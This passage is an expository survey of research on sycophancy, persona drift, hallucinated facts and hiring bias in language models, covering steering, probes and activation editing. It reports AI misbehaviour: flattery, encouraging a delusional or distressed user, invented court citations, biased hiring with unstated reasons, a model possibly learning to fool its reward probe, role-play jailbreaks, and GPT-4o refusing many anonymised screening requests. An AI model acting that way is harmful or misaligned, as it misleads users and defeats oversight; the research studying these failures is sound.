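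Preventative steering has a clearer advantage when a model already has the trait. The researchers trained a model to be strongly evil, then continued training it on similar data. Steering left its score 61 points lower than undefended training did, while the three prompts made a difference of less than one point. Single prompts worked somewhat better in a milder case but still reduced the trait far less than steering. For a company updating a chatbot that already flatters people, reducing an existing trait could matter more than preventing a new one.

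*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods more broadly, in nine experiments with models from five families. The unwanted traits included sycophancy and hate speech, and each model was also meant to learn something useful or harmless from the same data. Of the four existing methods tested, inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered the best compromises. Inoculation prompting was unreliable when the original model couldn't or wouldn't show the trait on request. After training, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, or even negated it, could also bring the trait back.

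In the researchers' own method, the model learns the task with a removable set of extra weights attached. These weights are already trained to show the unwanted trait. The method did better on average, and its basic form left fewer and weaker triggers. But the confidence intervals were wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Preventative steering can have side effects that a knowledge test misses. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised those traits to between 89 and 100%. The strongest preventative steering reduced sycophancy to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, 60% in Qwen2.5 7B and 76% in Qwen2.5 14B. Scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, hardly changed, but the larger Qwen model complied with 59% of unsafe requests on one benchmark, up from 42%, while its score on a second benchmark improved. Each result comes from a single training run,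 so small differences may be noise.

### Finding the training data responsible

Developers could avoid the problem earlier by removing the data that causes it. Chen and colleagues proposed scoring each training example with a persona vector. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$, the model writes its own answer $y'$, and the score is the difference between their activations along the vector:

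$$I(x,y) = v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big].$$

A high score for sycophancy means the training answer is more sycophantic than the model's own answer, $y'$, so training on it should make the model more sycophantic. Leaving out $y'$ makes the calculation faster, but the score can then also be high for answers that are no more sycophantic than the model's own.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad in a particular way, such as incorrect medical advice or insecure code. Removing the examples with the highest scores and retraining the models substantially reduced evil and sycophancy.

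The standard alternative is influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples. The persona-vector formula took 142 seconds, or 57 without the model's own answers, and often filtered examples about as well. The most accurate method combined a persona vector with influence functions and was no faster than influence functions alone.

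OpenAI's problem was harder than removing bad medical advice, because a single thumbs-up for a warm reply is unremarkable and a preference for flattery may show up only across many ratings. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoder features to find concepts that are significantly more common in the answers people preferred than in those they rejected. In Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, they found signals that encouraged sycophancy and weakened a model's resistance to jailbreaks.

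Their method rests on a standard result about training with a reward $r$. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ controls how far training may move from it, the ideal trained model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Training on a reward $r$ makes any behavior that raises it more common, including flattery. If $s(x,y)$ measures how flattering an answer is, a developer can train on $r - \lambda s$ instead, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers can also use steering, inoculation prompts or data removal to stop the model learning from the same signal.

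Bhalla and colleagues compared these four options on Llama 3.1 8B after planting traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance in 5% of the training prompts. All four reduced the traits substantially. Deleting individual tokens was less reliable for traits that affect a whole answer, while prompting, steering and the reward penalty worked more consistently. Interpretability seems more useful here for discovering an unwanted signal than for removing it, since an ordinary prompt is often enough to remove it.

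A capable language model could also read the training data and flag what looks harmful. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a system that predicts misalignment from training data and uses the same signals to choose examples to remove. Filtering real chat data this way often reduced misalignment in multiple-choice tests, but the benefit was unclear when the researchers examined the models' behaviour. Kowal and colleagues mainly compare persona vectors with influence functions, so their results don't show whether persona vectors would work better than this more obvious alternative.

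### Agreement and praise inside the model

The April update made ChatGPT praise people and endorse what they said. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) investigated whether these two behaviours have a common source. They gave models sums and simple factual questions, along with a user's claim that was sometimes false. In the main experiments, they used only questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so ignorance could not explain why it agreed with a false claim.

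In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The model therefore represents the two kinds of agreement differently, even though it may write the same words in both cases. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

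Steering confirmed that the directions affect behaviour separately. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the rates of the other behaviours by about one point at most. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed the rate of praise by 39 points and the rate of another behaviour by 8.

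The effects were weaker in more natural conversations. In one test, a user pressed a false belief over five turns, and steering Qwen3 30B towards false agreement made it give in only about a quarter of a turn earlier. These experiments mostly made models more sycophantic, so they are better evidence about how sycophancy is structured inside models than about how to prevent it.

Because of this separation, a company that tests only whether its chatbot accepts false claims could miss excessive praise. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most such praise exaggerates the quality of something the user has produced, which need not involve a factual error. A vector built from mixed examples can still reduce several kinds of sycophancy together, which explains why earlier work could steer "sycophancy" as one trait.

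*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) divides the behaviour differently. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that sycophancy can be built from vectors for personality traits, such as high sentimentality and low inquisitiveness.

A vector that affects sycophancy doesn't need to come from examples of it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used ready-made vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate to steer two models that were choosing between philosophical positions after hearing the user's opinion. On average, the role vectors had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, although they were almost perpendicular to it. In a small check for needless disagreement, Qwen still gave the correct answer to all 16 factual claims when steered towards the skeptic or the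 judge.

Random vectors of the same size also made Qwen less sycophantic, so some of the reported benefit may come simply from disturbing the model. The main comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, telling the model to act as a skeptic.

### Drift away from the assistant

The ready-made role vectors come from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles. They generated 1,200 replies for each role and averaged the activations of the replies that fitted it to get its vector. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction running from professional roles, such as consultant and reviewer, to fanciful ones, such as bard and ghost. The models' ordinary behaviour lay close to the professional end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average activation during ordinary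 replies minus the average of the role vectors.

To see whether models move along this axis by themselves, the researchers had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about code or editing, but drifted away when a simulated user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its consciousness. The user's latest message predicted a reply's position on the axis well, with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, so an ordinary practical question can bring the model back toward the assistant end.

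In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who thought they were discovering a theory of AI sentience, and continued after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In both cases, the model had already drifted far from the assistant end.

Distance along the axis is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure harm. It correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

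The proposed defence, activation capping, intervenes only when a model has drifted too far. With the axis $v$ scaled to length one and a threshold $\tau$, it replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big).$$

If the threshold is 2, capping raises an activation's component along the axis from 0.5 to 2 but leaves a component of 3 unchanged. Ordinary steering would have moved both. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded, which is close to the model's average as an assistant, and applied the cap at eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama.

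Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a role to get around the model's safety training. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat overstated. The evidence on drift in long conversations, which is closer to what happened to ChatGPT's users, is a handful of replayed examples. In these, the capped models stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama identified the user's messages as signs of serious distress.

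The experiments compared capped models with unmodified ones. During the drift conversations, the models had no system prompt, which a commercial chatbot normally has. It is therefore unknown whether a few sentences in a system prompt about handling distress or claims of AI consciousness would prevent most of the drift, but this would be easy to test. OpenAI first responded to the April update by editing the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm.

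Three of the five people who developed capping worked at Anthropic, but in January 2026 they still described putting it into production, along with alternatives such as preventative steering, as an open challenge. The evidence for inoculation prompting is more advanced. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used it in production reinforcement learning, where it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Emergent misalignment is the spread of misbehaviour from a narrow fault in training to a model's general conduct.

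## Invented facts

Chatbots also make up names, dates and references and present them as confidently as true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations. Court records document the harm unusually well because judges and opposing lawyers check citations, and judges publish their decisions.

### Fake cases in court

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned these, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such cases.

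The database listed 1,455 decisions in May 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the total had passed 2,000 by November, and that most of the decisions involved people who represented themselves. The database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses invented material that nobody noticed.

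Journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that were affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Some did not involve hallucinations, such as one in which a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. But invented cases do mislead professionals. A Guardian story quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search.

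These figures don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering.

### How a familiar name can switch off caution

Training a model only to predict text rewards guessing. Without its chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". In chat, it replied that it could find no record of an athlete with that name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to look for the cause of this difference, as it does for the bomb jailbreak.

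"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates whatever the question, so Claude declines by default. "Unknown name" features strengthen this tendency, and they also seem to be active by default when a name appears. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the other two groups and let Claude answer.

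This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher:

1. The chat format activated the "can't answer" features as usual.
2. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's name had.
3. Those features inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so Claude began an answer.
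4. Claude then named a plausible paper, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". It is famous in Karpathy's field, but Karpathy did not write it.

When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, Claude declined to answer, and none of the "known answer" features were active.

Interventions supported most of this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Claude assign Batkin a seemingly random sport and invent an answer about Batson. Weakening them enough in the Karpathy example made Claude decline to answer. But activating the "unknown name" features did not stop Claude from naming Jordan's sport, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism, and they traced only one natural error of this kind in detail.

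Applying the account to *Mata* requires a further inference, because the invented cases did not appear in the question as Karpathy's name did. The researchers did not test legal research, but they think the "known answer" features respond to topics as well as names, so a familiar legal topic might switch off the default in the same way.

### Features for known and unknown names

Earlier evidence comes from *Do I Know This Entity?*, a broader study of open models in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two sizes of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They excluded all other entities.

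They then searched sparse autoencoder features for ones that separated the two groups. For feature $j$ and entity type $t$, let $f$ be the share of names on which the feature is active. The score for detecting known names, and the rule for choosing the best feature, are

$$s_{j,t} = f_{j,t}^{\text{known}} - f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \min_t s_{j,t}.$$

Ranking features by their lowest score across types favours those that work for every type, so a feature that scores 0.8 on players but 0.2 on songs ranks below one that scores 0.5 on both. Reversing the subtraction finds features for unknown names. The best "known" feature responded to the film title "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" feature responded to "20 Angry Men". Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

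When the researchers steered the smaller Gemma chat model with the "unknown" feature, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. The features also affected recall. Attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attended less to unfamiliar names, and steering with the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to familiar ones.

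Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before chat training, yet the features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing ability to recognise names. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, and the researchers steered with vectors about twice as long as the activations. For these reasons, the experiments give clearer evidence of what the features can do than of what they normally do.

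Two studies qualify the account. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction could make it refuse every question about well-known entities or none about invented ones. A separate refusal direction in a later layer suppressed refusals without changing familiarity. But *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated fake names from real ones but made refusal words less likely.

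### Probes that flag inventions as they appear

A useful detector must find a few invented details in a long answer that is mostly true. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes one. To build it, the researchers had models write detailed answers about science, people, legal cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it. An item counted as invented if Claude found it unsupported or could not find enough information.

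These labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The probe gives every token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to an invented item. A label covers a whole phrase, but the error may lie in one token, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". Training therefore combines two penalties:

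$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i) + \omega\sum_s \ell\Big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\Big).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for an invented item and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label, and $w_i$ gives extra weight to tokens inside labelled phrases. The first sum covers every token, and the second uses only the highest-scoring token in each phrase $s$. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from many examples at first and later needs only one high score to catch an invented phrase.

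The researchers tested five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They compared the probes with measures of a model's uncertainty. Perplexity reflects how unlikely the model's words were under its own predictions, and entropy reflects how widely its probability was spread over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy compares the meanings of several sampled answers.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented item scores higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how many invented items each method caught at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items.

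| Method | AUC, long answers | AUC, medical answers | AUC, trivia | Caught in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 65% |
| Probe with extra trained weights in the model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 72% |

The medical questions came from a dataset that was not used in training. The probes' advantage is clearest on long answers. On trivia, entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (0.94 to 0.92), so a simple uncertainty measure can be enough for short factual questions.

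A probe can also stop an answer before the user sees it. On a difficult set of factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping answers with high probe scores improved accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

### Internal signals as training rewards

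Developers who catch an invented fact still have to decide what the model should write instead. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct itself.

Two probes locate factual claims in an answer and estimate whether each is invented. When they flag a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, correct or retract it. Two more probes estimate whether a correction or retraction succeeded, and this estimate serves as the reward if Gemma rates the text as readable and specific. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked nearly five million claims using web search and labeled 23% unsupported. That rate is probably higher than in ordinary use because the prompts called for as much detail as possible. Using the probes as rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, while using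 Gemini with web search each time would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but it kept the probes running after training and chose the best of 32 drafts for each correction. The original model wrote an average of 17.5 unsupported claims per answer. The trained model alone wrote 15.8, a 10% reduction. Inserting corrections while the model was writing lowered the average to 9.6, a further reduction of 35 percentage points, apparently because the corrections made the model more careful in the rest of the answer. The final 13 points came from successful corrections and retractions, minus the harm done to true claims. This step counts a false claim as resolved even though it stays in the text with a correction after it.

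| Setup, with probes running and corrections inserted | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 31% |
| Gemma fine-tuned on labelled corrections and retractions | 39% |
| Gemma trained with probe rewards, best of 32 drafts | 58% |

The fine-tuning result comes from one run, and fine-tuning did not reduce hallucinations without the probes. In another comparison, Gemma graded its own corrections. Using the probes to choose among 256 drafts from the untrained model gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on those grades made hallucinations more common.

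### Did the model learn to fool the probe?

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. This made it harder for the trained model to score well on the probes without improving, because it couldn't earn a reward by just changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that produced misleading probe scores on the frozen copy.

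They therefore had Gemini check the final answers with web searches, and manually reviewed more than 500 labels. The number of factual claims per answer hardly changed, from 63.6 to 63.4, so the model had not improved its score by making fewer claims. The probes that detect inventions were not part of the reward, and they caught about 62% of inventions before training and 61% after. This is good evidence against simple cheating, but Gemini had also supplied the labels used to train the probes, so the automatic checks could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers accept that a model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

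As a side effect, the training taught the model to treat every flag as correct, because keeping a flagged claim earned no reward. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept it in roughly 30 to 45% of cases, but the trained model almost never did. The probes raised only about one false flag per answer, but a bad retraction could spoil the text that followed. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the model first corrected a detail, then denied knowing the case and kept retracting its own statements. About 3% of answers went wrong in this way.

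### How much the tools owe to the mechanism

Oscar Obeso, Javier Ferrando and Neel Nanda worked on both the 2024 study of familiar names and the 2025 probes, so the team that built the probes knew the account of the mechanism well. But the probes learn from labelled examples and don't use the familiarity features or the "can't answer" default. The team chose names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries in the text and a model can check them online. In 2023, before either study of the mechanism, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained classifiers to detect false statements from activations.

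The probes worked almost as well when one model read text that another had written, with AUC usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A probe on the reading model has no access to the writing model's "can't answer" features, so it can't be detecting that they were switched off. Familiarity could still matter, since the probe may respond to names the reading model doesn't recognise, but nobody needed to establish this to build the probe.

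Goodfire's system draws more on these earlier probes and their prompts than on any explanation of hallucination. Its largest benefit came from inserting corrections into an unfinished answer, and Prasad and colleagues don't yet know why that makes the rest more accurate. The tools support using simple methods aimed at real failures, but they are weak evidence that finding a mechanism leads to a defence. A more direct defence based on the mechanism would be to strengthen the signal for unknown names, but in Gemma this also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

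A lawyer can also detect a fake legal citation by looking up the case, a baseline that needs no access to the model. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records. Internal probes are more useful for claims that have no such records to check against, or when searching for every detail would take too long.

### Inventions the account does not cover

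The familiarity account explains why Claude answered the Karpathy question, but it also suggests that a detector of unfamiliar names would miss the error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) studies this problem in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In its example, a model can use Barack Obama's strong association with Chicago to answer correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there.

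The researchers asked each model 12,293 factual questions, then blocked attention from the name in the question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and as an unassociated one otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

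Probes on Llama's activations distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated hallucinations. Some similarity between associated hallucinations and correct recall is unsurprising given how the answers were sorted, but the two also resembled each other in tests that did not rely on blocking attention. The probability of the answer, a black-box measure, did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.49.

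Training the model to decline had the same problem. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated hallucinations, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. Associated hallucinations matter because they are concentrated among popular subjects. For the most popular group, they made up 14% of all answers and nearly a third of the wrong ones. Cheang and colleagues tested short factual completions, so the figures may be different for long answers, where a probe can also use the invented words themselves.

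Other errors contain no unfamiliar name. A model can connect two real people or events wrongly, make a mistake in reasoning, or contradict a document it has just received. Obeso and colleagues' probes do not specifically target these errors, although they did detect many wrong answers to mathematics problems. Courts also see such errors. For *Mata*, Charlotin lists seven misrepresentations of case law alongside ten fabrications. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents should invent fewer cases, but they can still misstate what a case decided. Recognising the case's name does not prevent this.

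## Racial and gender bias in hiring decisions

A biased hiring decision is harder to catch than an invented court case, because each rejection can look reasonable by itself. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares candidates who differ only in race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025) made this comparison in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* and found that models that looked fair with simple prompts looked biased with realistic ones.

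### The same CV under different names

Karvonen and Marks took about 110 real CVs from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns, so that each CV appeared to come from a Black or White man or woman. They asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fairness.

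Earlier studies had found such instructions worked, and they did work on simple prompts. Among the four open models, the average gap between Black and White candidates' interview rates was 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to nearly 12. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer only yes or no, they showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

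All the substantial gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's page made little difference. The study doesn't explain why the details matter, and their effects were hard to predict. Replacing Meta with General Motors and telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates cut the racial gap in Gemma 3 12B from about 10 points to 5, but raised it from 2 to 5 in Gemma 2 27B.

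No instruction was reliably best either. One explicitly told the models not to favour historically disadvantaged groups or discriminate against them. With that instruction, the gap in Mistral was 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 points with the other three instructions, but the gap in Gemini was 11 points.

### Moving an activation to a neutral midpoint

Karvonen and Marks responded by editing the models' activations. They found directions for race and gender using short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, which a language model had written for an earlier study. They subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, as in the search for the refusal direction. They then divided each coordinate of the difference by its usual spread, so that a few highly variable coordinates would not dominate, and scaled the result to length one.

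Plain ablation would set the component along this direction $u$ to zero. Karvonen and Marks instead set it to a value $b$ halfway between the two groups' averages, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle \mu_1,u\rangle + \langle \mu_2,u\rangle\big), \qquad v' = v - \big(\langle v,u\rangle - b\big)\,u.$$

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that the average component along it is 30 for White candidates and 26 for Black candidates, which makes the midpoint 28. The same CV under two names might give these activations:

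| Name on the CV | Activation | Component along $u$ | After setting it to 28 | After setting it to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a White candidate | (25, 20) | 31 | (23.2, 17.6) | (6.4, −4.8) |
| Suggests a Black candidate | (21.4, 15.2) | 25 | (23.2, 17.6) | (6.4, −4.8) |

Both edits make the two candidates identical. But setting the component along $u$ to the midpoint moves each activation by only 3, while setting it to zero moves them by 31 and 25 and shrinks the first from a length of 32 to 8. Most of that component was common to both groups and had nothing to do with race. Later layers may depend on this shared part, and removing it may give them activations unlike any they normally receive.

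In early trials, setting the component to zero worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral, but the Gemma 3 models, whose activations are unusually large, could no longer give valid answers. The midpoint edit is a form of affine concept editing, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) introduced for steering refusal. In that paper, plain ablation made one model produce nonsense, and affine concept editing fixed this.

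### What the edit fixed and what it changed

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and token while the models read the realistic prompts. The table gives the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean the models favoured Black candidates. The last column shows the edit's effect on scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

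| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details, with edit | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |

Across the realistic settings, the average gaps that remained were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Some larger gaps ran in opposite directions and so partly cancelled out in these averages. With one instruction, the edited Mistral favoured White candidates by 3 points, and with another, the edited Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5 points, up from 4 before the edit. Each rate is based on only about 220 decisions, so some of this is probably noise.

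The edit also changed how many people got interviews. In Mistral, it closed the gap almost entirely by lowering the rate for Black candidates from 46% to 33%, close to the rate for White candidates. In Gemma 3 12B, the rates rose from 59% for Black candidates and 48% for White candidates to 67% for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts primarily to the correction of bias. Correcting bias can't fully explain the change in Gemma, because both groups ended up well above the favoured group's original rate. The edit must also have made the model more lenient, which an employer would want to know before using it.

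The edit also worked when Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead added membership of an alumni network, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. Gemma 3 12B favoured Howard and Morehouse alumni by nearly 8 points before the edit, and Georgetown and Emory alumni by about 2 points after it. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but if prestige were the main cause of the gap, a direction built from names and explicit mentions of race would be unlikely to remove most of it.

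This case supports both sides of the argument about toy tasks. The directions for race and gender were found using clean examples from artificial scenarios, and they also worked on real CVs and long prompts. They might not have, since Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan had earlier found that race representations in two small models transferred poorly between prompt formats. But the artificial scenarios could not have revealed the failure. With an instruction against bias, models already treated people almost equally in them, so a researcher who tested the edit only there would have found almost no bias to remove.

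The prompts were still a simulation. They contained no detailed job description, and no real applicant lost an interview.

### Reasons that leave out race and gender

When the commercial models wrote a short justification before deciding, the bias caused by adding details about Meta largely disappeared. It returned when the prompt also demanded highly selective hiring. Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and none mentioned race or gender. They also checked Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning on 63 CVs where changing the name had changed the decision, and again found no mention of either.

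In one pair of applications with the same CV, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker". It noted the government and military background in both, but described the skills as transferable for Williams and treated the background as a reason to doubt Baker.

The reasoning may still reflect the bias without mentioning it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave some of the same hiring prompts to Qwen3-8B and restarted its reasoning from many sentences to see which ones changed the decision. Calling a candidate overqualified, for example, made rejection much more likely. The candidate's name affected how often the model used particular justifications, which helps explain the biased outcomes. Comparing hundreds of transcripts can reveal this pattern, which a single transcript would not show.

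Some models do mention race. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's CV dataset and found that Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about candidates' backgrounds. Grok mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

### Later tests of the bias

Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read a sample of the CVs and propose factors that might affect decisions, rather than specifying the biases in advance. Their system then changed one factor at a time and kept those that altered the outcome but rarely appeared in the reasoning. It found unmentioned preferences for women in five of the seven models and for Black candidates in five, mostly of 3 to 5 points. It also found that one model, QwQ-32B, preferred Spanish speakers for a job that didn't require Spanish.

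This is a strong black-box baseline for detecting this bias. Karvonen and Marks had tried to predict from sparse autoencoder features which models would become biased, but they tested few models and could not consistently predict which instructions would fail. So far, internal methods have been more useful for correcting the bias than for detecting it.

Realistic details in a prompt don't always produce large racial or gender gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of invented candidates for 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates by at most 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. The prompts named the firm and location but didn't describe the company's culture or tell the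 model to be selective. The newer models may be fairer, or the test may have left out the details that trigger bias.

Karvonen and Marks also tested only IT jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a study of 98 occupations. The average gender gap in screening was near zero, but women were disadvantaged in some male-dominated occupations and favored in some female-dominated ones.

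A model can also give fair answers while its activations differ by race. In a preliminary paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no racial gap in Gemma 3 12B's decisions on invented mortgage applications. Yet shifting the model's activations by the average difference between those for Black and White applicants could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds. The researchers multiplied that difference by up to 40, so the result is better evidence of what an attacker with access to the weights could do than of how the model would treat ordinary applicants. They tried to trace the difference to particular sparse autoencoder features but failed.

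### Cheaper defences and use by employers

Employers can simply remove names from CVs. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared this with an instruction to ignore gender, using Japanese CVs and five models. Women scored slightly higher than men with the same CV, by 0.16 on a ten-point scale. The instruction made no significant difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the advantage, as expected, because the male and female versions then contained exactly the same text. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

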